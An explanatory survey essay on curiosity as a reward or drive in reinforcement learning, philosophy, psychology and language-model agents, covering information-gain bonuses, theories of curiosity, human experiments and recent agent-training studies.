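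The derivation does not determine how much reward a bit of information is worth, because the designer still chooses the unit of reward. With a weight of 1, looking at C's card is worth 0.69, more than the 0.6 from pulling A, so the agent looks. If the designer records the same payments in tenths, pulling A gives 6 and the agent doesn't look. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences determine rewards only up to such a change of scale, so a goal about payments alone cannot determine what a bit is worth.

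The experiments by Cooper and Velasquez also suggest that no single weight is right for every task. A weight of 1 earned the most reward in two of their five test environments, and a weight of 0.5 did so in the other three. In one of those three, the penalty for a wrong choice was no larger than the reward for a right one, and an agent with a weight of 1 made too many observations. The bonus helped most where planning was hard. On a grid of 64 squares, the agent with the bonus succeeded 66.5 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent for an agent that planned equally far ahead for reward alone. Here the bonus made up for a short planning horizon, so information served as a means to reward.

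Rosas and colleagues describe a different kind of freedom in standard decision theory, where a person describing an agent can exchange part of its beliefs for part of its rewards without changing any of its choices. One version multiplies the probability of each outcome by 1 plus its reward, rescales the probabilities to add up to one, and divides each reward by the same 1 plus the reward. For lever B, the probability of a payment rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and the reward for a payment becomes 1/2, so the expected reward of one pull is 1/3. A's reward becomes 0.375. The agent still prefers A, and an onlooker could not use its choices to tell the two descriptions apart.

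Whether curiosity is written into beliefs or rewards still matters. Under the new description, the uncertainty about B is 0.92 bits instead of one, so a reward per bit would give a different total. The probabilities also depend on the agent's plans, since the agent gives B a 2/3 chance of paying if it is going to pull B, and 1/2 if it is going to pull A. A reward for knowledge of the machine needs beliefs that don't depend on those plans.

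### What the agent does with the reward

A designer can write a reward for almost any goal by adding enough memory to the state, so whether curiosity "is" a reward is largely a dispute about words. The agent's behavior depends on whether its learning method has access to that memory.

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 10 for finding out the colour of the card, which lever C reveals. The agent knows that A gives 0.6, and B gives nothing. It considers only immediate reward, keeps one estimate for each lever, and moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards each result. After the first look, its estimate for C rises from 0 to 1, so it pulls C five more times without reward before the estimate drops to 0.59, below A's 0.6. An agent that keeps separate estimates for when it knows the colour and when it doesn't goes back to A right after the first look. Both agents have the same reward,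 but only the one that doesn't remember whether it knows the colour behaves as Ady and colleagues fear.

Keeping a separate estimate for each belief is practical for one card. Richer beliefs seldom recur, so the agent has to plan or generalise rather than rely on plain trial and error. Araya-López and colleagues prove that if the reward is convex in the belief, as most measures of certainty are, the value function is convex too, so existing planning methods need only limited changes. Later planners handle larger problems, and *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) describes one that updates belief rewards incrementally as it refines its beliefs. But these planners need a model of the environment, which an agent that learns by trial and error does not have.

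A belief reward also rewards an agent for being confident, whether or not it is right. A customer who starts out 96 per cent sure of the wrong explanation for the floorboard would meet the 95 per cent standard without taking any action. Rewarding a correct answer avoids this, but the environment then has to check the answer.

The reward also does not stop by itself when the question is answered. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step while it is at least 70 per cent sure whether the lamp is on. It has to look again every four or five minutes to keep getting the reward, whereas an agent with a single reward for finding out looks once. The repeated reward is for staying informed, which is a different goal from getting an answer. To reward only getting an answer, the designer has to record that the question has been answered or end the task at that point.

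### Payment and curiosity in people

All these calculations assume that the agent can add one reward to another without changing what either is worth, which can fail in people. In a 1973 experiment, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised a certificate for drawing to some nursery-school children who already liked to draw. A week or two later, with no certificate on offer, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had been promised nothing. Psychologists call this loss of interest the undermining effect. Children who had received the certificate as a surprise did not show it.

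In a 2010 study by Kou Murayama and colleagues, participants tried to stop a stopwatch at exactly five seconds, and one group earned money for each success. When participants could do as they liked afterwards, the paid group played less than the other group. In a later round where no one earned money, the previously paid group's striatum, a brain region involved in reward, responded much less to the task than before.

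Researchers dispute how common the effect is. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments in 1999 and found that expected payments reduced people's later interest in enjoyable tasks, while praise tended to increase it. Other reviewers have argued that the loss occurs only under narrow conditions. Most of these experiments concern enjoyable activities, not the desire for an answer. Murayama and Christof Kuhbandner came closer in 2011, when they promised some participants money for correct answers to trivia questions. A week later, the money had improved memory for the boring questions but had neither helped nor harmed memory for the interesting ones.

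Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that an answer is a reward. Ady and colleagues cite a study by Jepma and colleagues in which the striatum responded more strongly when a blurred picture was followed by its clear version than when it was followed by an unrelated clear picture. The striatum is also involved in relief from pain, so the response could mean either that the answer gave pleasure or that it ended discomfort.

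An agent that adds its rewards together would not show the undermining effect. If lever A stopped paying, the agent's reward for learning the colour of the card would be the same as before, and it would no longer give up a payment by looking. A designer could reproduce the effect by making the weight on curiosity depend on past payments. Preferences over whole histories allow this, so the effect does not refute the reward hypothesis. The effect may not even require a change in reward. Lepper and colleagues thought that children who had drawn for a certificate came to see drawing as a way to get one. On that explanation, the promise changed what the children believed about themselves. The surprise certificates fit this, because the children who received them could not have been drawing to earn them.

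## Whether a curious agent must represent what it knows

An agent rewarded for knowledge needs some record of what it has learned, but the record can be crude. An agent that follows a visit count or a prediction error usually learns something, although neither signal involves any notion of knowledge. Another agent's goal might be to know a particular thing. Philosophers have debated which description fits curious people and animals, and their arguments also apply to machines.

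### Hunger and nourishment

Many philosophers and psychologists define curiosity as a desire to know. Peter Carruthers objects in *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024) that this definition requires too much of animals. Wanting to know something seems to require an idea of knowing, and researchers dispute whether even monkeys have one. Yet other animals appear curious too. Rats explore mazes, and pigeons give something up to learn early whether food is coming.

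Whitcomb (2010), in *Curiosity was framed*, separates what a desire is about from what satisfies it. Aristotle could be thirsty without having heard of H2O, although H2O was what he needed. Whitcomb thinks curiosity requires even less understanding of what would satisfy it, because a curious small child may have no concept of knowledge. The child's curiosity is about a question, such as what is in the box, but only knowledge satisfies it. Whitcomb compares this with hunger, which only nourishment satisfies. A pill that makes someone feel nourished does not satisfy their hunger, and feeling sure of an answer does not satisfy curiosity unless the person knows it.

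Whitcomb means knowledge, which requires more than a true belief held for good reasons. Someone with a ticket in a huge lottery has excellent reason to believe it will lose, and is probably right. Whitcomb argues that they may stop looking into whether it will lose but should not treat the question as settled.

Carruthers uses the comparison with hunger differently. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* accepts that knowledge ends curiosity and that curiosity's function is to produce knowledge. But a hungry animal does not have to think of nutrition as its goal. It may just want to eat the thing in front of it, and a curious rat may just feel an urge to sniff. So far Whitcomb and Carruthers can both be right, since Whitcomb describes what satisfies curiosity and Carruthers describes what goes on in the animal's mind.

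Carruthers used to agree with Whitcomb that curiosity has a question as its content, but now thinks that many animals can be curious without one. A rat pup's urge to explore a new maze fades gradually as it learns the layout. A question such as "What is around here?" doesn't fade gradually, because any single fact about the surroundings seems to answer it. Animals also weigh curiosity against other motives, as when someone wants both to watch a bear and to run from it, and it is unclear how a question alone could be weighed against another motive.

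On the motoric theory, a signal of ignorance in the brain triggers urges to approach, sniff or look. Suppose a chimpanzee hears the second-ranking male threaten the leader. The groups of neurons that represent the two possible winners inhibit each other, so neither prediction wins. Carruthers thinks another group of neurons becomes active in such cases and represents ignorance itself. Curiosity often begins almost immediately, which would be hard to explain if the brain first had to wait for the competing predictions to fail. The animal needs no concept of ignorance or awareness of its own mind to have this signal.

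Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, argues that an agent can desire to know something without having a concept of knowledge, as long as it can detect that it lacks the knowledge and reliably acts to gain it. Haziza defines curiosity more narrowly, as a desire to come to know something for its own sake, so someone who needs medicine may want to know whether the pharmacy is open without being curious about it. Other desires can outweigh curiosity. A person may be curious about what is in a box but leave it shut because they have learned that knowing the contents would kill them.

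On Haziza's definition, the rat in the maze wants to know its way around. Carruthers describes much the same processes in the rat but denies that knowing is its goal. Much of their disagreement is therefore about which inner states count as having a goal.

### Surprise as the signal

In *Natural curiosity*, Nagel (2023) defends the view that curiosity is a desire for knowledge, but bases it on reinforcement learning. Nagel claims that curiosity makes gaining knowledge a direct goal instead of a by-product of looking for food or safety. The animal doesn't need to understand what knowledge is, because its reward is surprise, which usually comes when it has learned something. Similarly, thirst functions to keep the body's fluids in balance, but neurons in the forebrain respond to the concentration of ions. A surprising illusion can, however, leave the animal with a false belief.

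The chess program AlphaZero came to know a great deal about chess without curiosity. Its only reward depended on whether it won or lost. Nagel points out that chess players see the whole board and soon find out whether they have won, while an animal sees little of its world and seldom finds food. An animal rewarded only for eating would learn too slowly.

Nagel has two main objections to Carruthers. The first is that curious animals look for things to learn before anything has puzzled them. For example, rats that had gone without food for 24 hours explored fresh bedding before eating food in plain view. Someone can also grow more curious each day about a sealed envelope on a hall table, although it looks the same. The second objection is to an earlier version of Carruthers's theory, in which forming a belief sometimes seems enough to satisfy curiosity. An animal rewarded for settling its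 doubts, whether correctly or not, would become more decisive but not necessarily better informed.

The second objection also applies to Nagel's theory, because surprise does not guarantee knowledge either. Nagel accepts this and treats surprise as a stand-in that normally accompanies learning. In this theory, the animal gets a direct reward for something closely connected with knowledge, but that doesn't show that the animal represents knowledge as what it wants.

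An experiment by Hsee and Ruan, which Nagel describes, suggests how strong this reward can be. People waiting in a room could click 30 pens. The ten with red stickers always gave a painful shock, the ten with green stickers never did, and the ten with yellow stickers might or might not. In four minutes, participants clicked an average of 4.16 yellow pens, 1.69 green ones and 1.03 red ones. Nagel suggests that a yellow pen is more attractive than a coin because clicking it reveals something lasting, which is whether that pen gives shocks. The experiment did not include a coin, so it cannot separate the appeal of learning about a pen from the appeal of a gamble.

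### What people think they know

If curiosity follows a signal of ignorance, it should depend on how much people think they know, which may differ from how much they actually know. An online experiment tested this with 100 trivia questions. For each question, participants guessed the answer, rated how close they thought their guess was, and rated their curiosity. Three judges separately rated how close the guess was. The analysis covered 87 people and the 5,973 cases in which they guessed wrong and knew they were wrong.

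Curiosity correlated at 0.23 with people's own estimates and at only 0.09 with the judges' ratings. Even people's own estimates accounted for just 5 per cent of the variation in curiosity, and each person gave their estimate and curiosity rating within moments of each other, which may have made the two more alike. In a later memory test, by contrast, the judges' ratings and curiosity each predicted whether people remembered an answer, while people's own estimates added little.

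*The limits of curiosity* (2024) reports a study with blurred pictures that distinguished two kinds of confidence. Curiosity was especially high when people had low or medium confidence in their knowledge, but it rose steadily with their confidence that they were right. People's own sense of the gap in their knowledge best predicted learning, which conflicts with the trivia result.

Both studies asked people to judge their own knowledge, so they cannot show whether people do this when nobody asks. *A Functional Approach to Explanation-Seeking Curiosity* (2020) has the same limitation. In its three studies with 877 people, expectations about the future were the strongest predictors of whether someone wanted an explanation. People can evidently consider the prospect of learning, but a rat may explore without doing so.

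### When novelty is a good guide

A simple signal can work well if it suits the environment. Dubey and Griffiths (2020) assumed that curiosity should lead people to whatever most increases the usefulness of their knowledge. They argued that the best target depends on whether past encounters help predict what a person will need to know.

As a simplified illustration, suppose each encounter with an item teaches the agent half of what it doesn't yet know about the item. The value of another encounter is the amount the agent would learn multiplied by the probability that it will need the item later. The table gives relative values for two environments.

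| Earlier encounters | Value if all items are equally likely to come up later | Value if items come up in proportion to past encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

In the first environment, the agent should look at whatever is newest. In the second, it should prefer things it partly knows, because it may never meet the unfamiliar ones again. Dubey and Griffiths could therefore explain why some experiments find that people prefer novelty and others that they prefer partial knowledge. An animal could gain useful knowledge without doing this calculation, by following novelty or partial familiarity, if evolution had fitted those signals to its surroundings.

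People sometimes choose a new option even when a familiar one is more rewarding. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes an experiment by Gershman and Niv in which participants chose between a familiar option that gave a reward half the time and a new one that gave a reward a fifth of the time. They chose the new option in more than 40 per cent of trials, even though their earlier experience suggested that the familiar one was better.

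### Novelty or information gain

These choices took a single step, whereas exploring usually takes many. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had people search for rewards that took several unrewarded steps to reach. One region of the environment was a "noisy television", highly random and without rewards. An agent that seeks information gain should lose interest in such a region once it has learned the probabilities, while an agent that seeks novelty can stay interested as long as the region has places it has rarely seen.

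Participants who still hoped for a better reward kept returning to the random region. Those with less hope returned less often, but were still drawn to it even when they had no prospect of a better reward than they already had. Novelty explained their choices more accurately than information gain or surprise.

This is evidence that surprise is not the only signal behind human curiosity, and it suggests that people do not always explore to learn as much as possible. But the participants were looking for rewards in one kind of environment and had no particular question to answer, so the result does not show what people do when they want a specific answer, such as how a story ends.

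Simulations by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity*, suggest that how well a curious agent explores depends heavily on the layout of its environment. They compared agents with six intrinsic rewards in artificial worlds of rooms and corridors. When the places formed a line, novelty-seekers were among the best at discovering them and learning how the world worked, but when the places branched like a tree, novelty-seekers were among the worst, because they sometimes preferred a place they had seldom visited to an action they had never tried, and so missed whole branches.

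An earlier experiment found that novelty was the main drive of human exploration, but its world was much like the line, so Gruaz and colleagues suggest repeating it in a branching one. Across 135 kinds of world, information gain was the best reward for discovering places and building an accurate model, while novelty was best for spreading visits evenly. An equal mixture of the two came close to the best result on all three measures. People who follow novelty might therefore be using a sensible strategy for a changing world, where they need to go back and check, or they might be using the better strategy of combining novelty with information gain, which the earlier experiment could not detect.

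### A number or a list of questions

A machine can represent its ignorance as a number attached to each prediction. For the four levers, the number might be the expected information gain, which starts at one bit each for B and C and zero for A and D. Another machine might keep a list of questions: "Does B pay?" and "What colour is C's card?" Both machines represent what they don't know, and each form makes some actions easier.

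Either machine can use its record to decide when to stop investigating C. The first stops when the number reaches zero, and the second when it crosses out the question. They differ when certainty is out of reach. Before a lottery draw, someone who holds one of a million tickets has only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about whether it will win. A machine that treated anything below 0.01 bits as settled would never check the result. A machine with a list could mark the question as waiting for the draw, stop working on it, and check the result when it came out. This matches Whitcomb's distinction between suspending an inquiry and closing it. Either machine will stop too soon, though, if it believes a false answer.

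An agent can hand over a decision using only a number, such as how much it expects to learn. Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues designed, can let its mentor act when it expects to learn from doing so, without putting a question into words. A number is less useful for asking someone who is not there. If a robot can report only that it is unsure what it will see in the kitchen, a helper cannot tell whether it needs to know what is in the cupboard or where the light switch is. A robot with a list of questions can send the question itself, compare two people's answers, and avoid asking again.

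A machine without such a list could still learn to ask questions. Carruthers describes how a child might learn this when a parent reading a story wonders aloud what the little bear will do and then turns the page. The child finds that such words lead to satisfying discoveries and begins to use them. A machine could likewise learn that typing a question tends to lower its uncertainty. It would then ask questions it had not stored beforehand, although it would need to remember each one to recognise the answer.

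Planning depends mainly on the agent's model of the world. Suppose someone has written the colour of C's card on a sheet of paper in the next room. A machine that knows this can work out that reading the sheet would give it one bit of information, and it can go there without explicitly representing the question of what colour the card is. If a machine represents the question but doesn't know about the sheet, it can only learn the colour by pulling C.

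An agent's plan also depends on the kind of uncertainty it has. Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2019) used simulated agents to separate uncertainty about the current situation from uncertainty about how the world works. A robot that doesn't know which of two kitchens it is in should look for a landmark, while one that doesn't know whether a handle opens a door should try the handle. If the robot combined both kinds of uncertainty into a single number, it couldn't use that number to decide which to do.

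Nagel describes agents, designed by Haber and colleagues in 2018, that have one model to predict what will happen and another to predict where the first will be wrong. The second model lets them choose sequences of actions that lead to places where they expect their predictions to be wrong. These agents represent the limits of their own knowledge without asking any particular question.

A list also has drawbacks. Someone has to decide what counts as an answer, which is Carruthers's difficulty with the rat pup and the question of what is around it. The list contains only questions the machine can formulate. If a fifth lever appeared with no label, a signal for novelty or uncertainty could draw the machine to it before the machine had any question about it.

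## Whether language-model agents seek knowledge

A language model can write a question about almost anything, such as an unlabelled lever, because it has learned from text how people ask questions. But an agent built on that model may not look for the answer. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current agents explore "stochastically", meaning that they vary their actions without choosing them based on what they would learn from them. They want researchers to reserve the word "curiosity" for systems that do more than this.

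### Five commitments

With its weights fixed, a language model always gives the same probabilities for the next word or piece of a word when it is given the same context. Several popular ways of making a model explore only change how a program draws words from these probabilities. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more frequent, best-of-N sampling draws several answers and keeps one, and tree search follows several lines of reasoning. If someone asked a model a hundred times for the colour of the card behind lever C, it might answer red 52 times and blue 48 times without learning anything about the card.

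Amayuelas and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, draw on older research into machine curiosity to identify four commitments that a curious system must meet. A fifth applies when nobody has told the system what to study.

1. **Predict the environment.** The system predicts how the environment will respond to its actions, as opposed to what the system itself is likely to write.
2. **Update from interaction.** Its predictions improve during the task because of what it has just observed, and not only because of earlier training or a document it looked up.
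3. **Act to learn.** It chooses actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions.
4. **Retain the improvement.** What it has learned can still guide its choices after the original observations have left its context.
5. **Choose what to investigate.** It decides for itself what is worth predicting.

One example is an agent that studies a new material. A random explorer generates varied hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its context. A curious agent keeps competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for the available experiments, runs the most informative experiment and carries the revised hypotheses forward. This treats curiosity as a reward for learning. The commitments do not require the agent to prefer one answer over another.

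Some methods that their designers call curious fail the first commitment because they reward a model for writing text to which it assigns low probability. Such a bonus would reward an unusual remark about lever C whether or not the agent pulled it. Other systems store written reflections on past failures or build a library of skills written as programs. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that these systems retain something but find no component that makes predictions and is scored on them, so the systems cannot choose actions to improve their predictions.

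Amayuelas and colleagues judge whether a system is curious by its design. When nobody can inspect the relevant computation, they conclude only that curiosity has not been demonstrated, and they propose behavioural tests. Much of the computation inside a language model cannot be inspected, so their unqualified claim that current agents do not explore curiously is stronger than their own rule allows.

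### Context as a knowledge state

One weakness in the point about fixed weights is that a model can learn from its context. Once it has seen the red card there, it will predict red for the next pull of C, although no weight has changed. The context functions as a knowledge state. Similarly, a Bayesian agent applies one fixed rule to a growing body of evidence, and the agent with the coin of unknown bias learns from its tosses even though its formula stays the same.

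Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a model's training can supply the predictions and that its context can update them. But they argue that a growing context does not make the agent choose actions in order to learn, and that the agent loses its improvements when the context fills up and the observations drop out. They say no change to the prompt or sampling method can fix either problem.

The reply about choosing actions is sound, but it shifts the fault from the fixed function to the way the agent uses it. The reply about retention is weaker, because an agent can write the card's colour in a file, and their own definition allows a system to keep its improvements outside the model. The remark about prompts is a prediction that they did not test. Someone could test it by instructing a model to follow the recipe from their materials example.

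Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, come closer to such an experiment. They trained a network to predict results in many randomly generated environments and then froze it. A second network learned which actions to take, and its reward came only from the frozen network's predictions. One reward measures how much an observation $s_t$ improves the predictions of everything that comes later:

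$$r_t = \sum_{t'>t} \Big[\log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t'}) - \log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t'} \text{ with } s_t \text{ hidden})\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the frozen network's prediction and $h_{t'}$ is the history up to step $t'$. Another reward, a form of Schmidhuber's learning progress, measures how much better the network would predict the same result if it happened again.

For lever D with an unknown bias, the expected information gain from the first toss is 0.279 bits. If the agent tosses the coin only once more, the first reward averages 0.082 bits, the same as Little and Sommer's predicted information gain. With 99 more tosses, it averages about 0.272 bits. The learning-progress reward is 0.415 bits. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that when results do not depend on the current state, as with the levers, the true gain always lies between the averages of these two rewards. Oddly, the first reward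 gives the agent its bit for seeing lever C's card only if the agent pulls C again later, since otherwise the card doesn't help it predict anything.

They also prove that no reward computed from a finite number of the network's predictions equals the information gain in every environment where each result depends on the current state. Suppose the machine keeps D's last toss on display for one more step. Seeing a toss then helps the network predict the next display, so the first reward gives a bit for every toss, even if the agent already knows everything about the machine.

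The experiments covered three settings in which results did not depend on the current state: an unknown function with noisy regions, the code-breaking game Mastermind, and a puzzle about how potions change stones. A reward for surprise worked well in Mastermind and the potion puzzle, which had no noise. With noise, agents given that reward collected less useful data than agents acting at random. Both learning rewards worked well in all three settings.

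Amayuelas and colleagues cite the work of Elmoznino and colleagues as showing that the method succeeds only when actions do not change the environment. The theorem only rules out an exact measure of information gain, and Elmoznino and colleagues did not test how well an approximate one would do. Their network was a specialist, trained on the same kinds of environment used in the tests. They warn that large general models often give badly calibrated probabilities, that context length limits how long an agent can keep learning, and that improvement slows as the context fills. Still, the work shows that a frozen model can serve as the knowledge state of an agent that acts to learn, if the part that chooses actions is trained.

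### Finding information and ignoring it

Many agents now run commands, read the results and revise their work, which looks like investigation. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that interacting with an environment is necessary for curiosity but not sufficient. Their main evidence comes from *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, in which Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would come across them.

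In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for everyday jobs such as email, it was available through a command described in its help text as giving the complete solution to the task. Agents made ten attempts at each task. The table gives results for the model gpt-oss-120b.

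| Test | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution | Attempts in which it used the solution | Success with no solution planted | Success with a solution planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

When Engländer and colleagues explicitly told the agent to run the file, it solved 81.7 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tasks. Opening the file could therefore raise the success rate by up to 37 percentage points, and it took only one command. An agent that explored well for reward would have opened it every time, so these agents fall short even if information matters only as a means to reward.

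The agents might have suspected a trap or thought it improper to use a ready-made answer. To check, Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' written reasoning in the attempts where they saw the solution but did not use it, and it found no case of suspicion. In Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b stated a preference for its own approach in about 5 per cent of these attempts and never mentioned the solution in half of them. In SWE-Bench Verified, it did not mention the solution in 97 per cent. The check is not conclusive, because written reasoning can leave out a reluctance that the model acquired in training.

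Small changes had large effects, which suggests that the agents often failed to notice that the solution mattered. Prompting the agent, when it found the solution, to consider whether anything it had seen could be relevant raised use of the solution in Terminal-Bench from 37 to 53 per cent. More reasoning before each action raised it from 11 to 37 per cent. Giving the agent a special file-editing tool lowered use of the solution in SWE-Bench Verified, in one set-up from 16.0 to 8.4 per cent, although it helped the agent solve more tasks. Telling the agent to investigate every file it found gave the best results even on the original Terminal-Bench, raising success from 40.0 to 44.5 per cent. Engländer and colleagues also tried three training methods, one of which removed files during a task and then put them back, but none made agents more likely to use the solutions.

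All the models in the study date from 2025, and stronger ones may behave differently. The study also measures whether agents act on information, not whether their predictions improve. An agent could learn what the command does from the help text and still never run it. The results are therefore better evidence about whether agents act to learn than about whether they update from interaction, which is what Amayuelas and colleagues cite them for.

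### Training a model to explore

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so a critic could say that training on an environment meets the requirement for better predictions. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that the weights change across training runs and not in response to what the agent has just observed. They recognise that meta-reinforcement learning complicates this reply, because it trains a model to learn from its context during the task.

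LaMer, the method in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, does this with a four-billion-parameter model. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same task and, after each failure, writes a reflection that it can read during the next attempt. In training, each attempt also receives 0.6 of the credit for success on the next one, so a failed attempt that reveals something still earns credit. The table compares LaMer with the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method, which used the same amount of experience for each update.

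| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three attempts | LaMer, within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Finding products in an online shop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and the shop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as exploration should lead it to do. LaMer also did better on two kinds of household task not seen in training, solving 81 per cent of tasks that involved cooling an object, against 58 per cent with ordinary training. Agents that kept only their reflections did better than agents that also kept a full record of their moves, reaching 80.5 per cent success in Minesweeper. Agents can evidently use a short note to carry what they have learned from one attempt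 to the next.

The work also measures exploration by how much the agent's sequences of moves vary, a kind of variation that Amayuelas and colleagues would call sampling. The agent's improvement between attempts is better evidence of exploration. But LaMer rewards only success at the task, so the agent, like Duff's planner, learns to seek information for the reward it will later bring.

### Rewards for good questions

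Researchers have also begun to reward models directly for the information their questions bring in. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained small models on Twenty Questions, in which a player has to identify a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, they measured the probability $b_t$ that the model gave to the right word and added a reward of

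$$\lambda \max\!\left(\log \frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}},\, 0\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight. The larger of their two models guessed the word in 33.7 per cent of games. The same model trained only on winning or losing managed 24.4 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without this training, 14.4 per cent.

The reward does not fall when the model becomes less sure of the right answer, so the model can lose confidence, regain it and earn the same reward twice. Auzina and colleagues found that ignoring these drops in confidence made training more stable, and they reduce the risk of repeated rewards with a penalty for long games. A deeper limitation is that the reward measures how close the model has come to the right answer, so the experimenters must already know that answer during training.

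Other systems also depend on a known answer. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines "information gain" as how much of the correct answer the search results contain. *RPS* (2026) rewards each round of a conversation for bringing the model's picture of a user closer to what the user is holding back. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) rewards a question for the facts it draws out and for the quality of the final answers that tend to follow it, and subtracts a penalty for each turn.

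*StreamDuo* (2026) ties the reward more closely to gaps in the model's own knowledge. It describes a system that comments on live video games and can ask a research assistant for facts. To find moments when asking would have been useful, a frozen copy of the commentator computes the probability of a human commentator's line with and without the answer in its context. If the answer makes the line much more probable, the moment becomes a training example for asking. The model therefore learns to ask which boss is which if it cannot tell two of them apart, but not to ask about a main character it already recognises.

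The phone agent in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* uses a related signal while it works. It describes the next screen it expects, describes the one that appears, and adds the difference between the two descriptions to a running score for the app it is using. When the score passes a threshold, the agent looks for documentation. This method raised the success rate on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, by an average of six percentage points.

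All these systems seek information for a task someone has set, so they would look at C's card only if someone had a use for the colour.

### Learning without a task

Two systems go further by removing the task. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) uses a text game with no score, in which water makes seeds grow and grown plants feed baby animals. A small language model predicts the result of each action using written hypotheses about the game. The same model also proposes changes to the hypotheses, and the program tends to keep those that make recent events more probable. A separate, much smaller network chooses the actions and receives a reward based on the predictions.

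Levy and colleagues compared three such rewards. In the table, a score of 1 would mean perfect predictions throughout, and 0 means predictions no better than those made without hypotheses.

| How the system chose actions | Growing a plant | Growing a large animal |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Reward for prediction error | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Reward for learning progress on each event | −0.07 | 0.08 |
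| Reward for learning progress on groups of similar events | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Prediction error beat both kinds of learning progress, the opposite of what is usually argued. Progress on single events was too noisy, and the agent that followed it mostly collected examples of walking about. Grouping events reduced the noise, but a person had to define the groups. Prediction error had an advantage in this game because the complicated events were also the hardest for the model to predict, so the reward led the agent to them. Levy and colleagues do not expect the complicated events to be the hardest to predict in richer worlds. They also did not add a source of noise like lever D, which is where prediction error usually fails.

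WorldLLM, which Amayuelas and colleagues present as an example of the four commitments in one system, meets them only loosely. The language model predicts events and proposes hypotheses, but the small network does the exploring. The program checks new hypotheses only against the latest batch of events, so it can lose what it learned earlier. When Levy and colleagues changed the wording of the game's descriptions, the hypotheses no longer helped the model predict growth at all.

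In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) gave a language model scientific datasets but no research question. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs a program to test it, and uses the result to propose more. Its reward depends on a change in the model's belief. To measure this, the system asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, runs the test, and asks again. It calculates the probability before the test from the first set of answers, and the probability after the test from both sets combined.

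Suppose the model answers "true" eight times out of ten before the test and once out of ten after it. The estimated probability that the hypothesis is true falls from 0.75 to 0.45, and the hypothesis earns a reward of 1 because the estimate has crossed one half. If the answers go from six out of ten to ten out of ten, the estimate rises from 0.58 to 0.77 and the reward is 0, although the model has become more certain. The system therefore looks for results that reverse the model's judgment and ignores much of what the model learns when a result confirms it. A faulty analysis that reversed the judgment would earn the same reward as a sound one.

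Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with a limit of 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29 per cent more results that were surprising to the model than other search methods did. In a study with more than 500 hypotheses, two thirds of the results that surprised the model also surprised domain experts. This is evidence that the model's expectations resemble those of experts, which makes its surprise a useful guide, but false results can surprise experts too.

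Amayuelas and colleagues judge that AutoDiscovery comes closest to choosing what to investigate, although people still supply the data. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) describes a similar limit in agents that plan and use tools. These agents can pursue known unknowns but cannot notice gaps outside their picture of the task.

Writing new questions is easier to automate than deciding which ones matter. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) uses one model to write questions that train another. The basic reward is highest when the second model answers correctly about half the time, with a penalty for near-duplicate questions. But the second model would also guess a fair coin toss correctly half the time, however long it trained, so difficulty alone does not show that there is anything to learn. The method adds an estimate of "learnable information gain" to the reward.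 Even so, the question-writing model works from a fixed prompt and is rewarded for how its questions help the other model's training, whether or not anyone wanted to know the answers.

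## How to test what an agent is seeking

You can't tell from an agent's score alone why it explored. Suppose two agents each get 100 pulls on the four-lever machine, where lever B gives one point per pull. An agent that cares only about reward pulls B every time and scores 100. An agent that also wants to see the card behind lever C pulls C once and scores 99. The scores are nearly the same, but the second agent gave up a point to learn a fact it could not use. An agent with a poor score may have followed its own interests or may just have searched badly for reward. To find out why an agent explored, a tester has to look at what it chose, what it predicted and how it responded when the situation changed.

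### One environment, several drives

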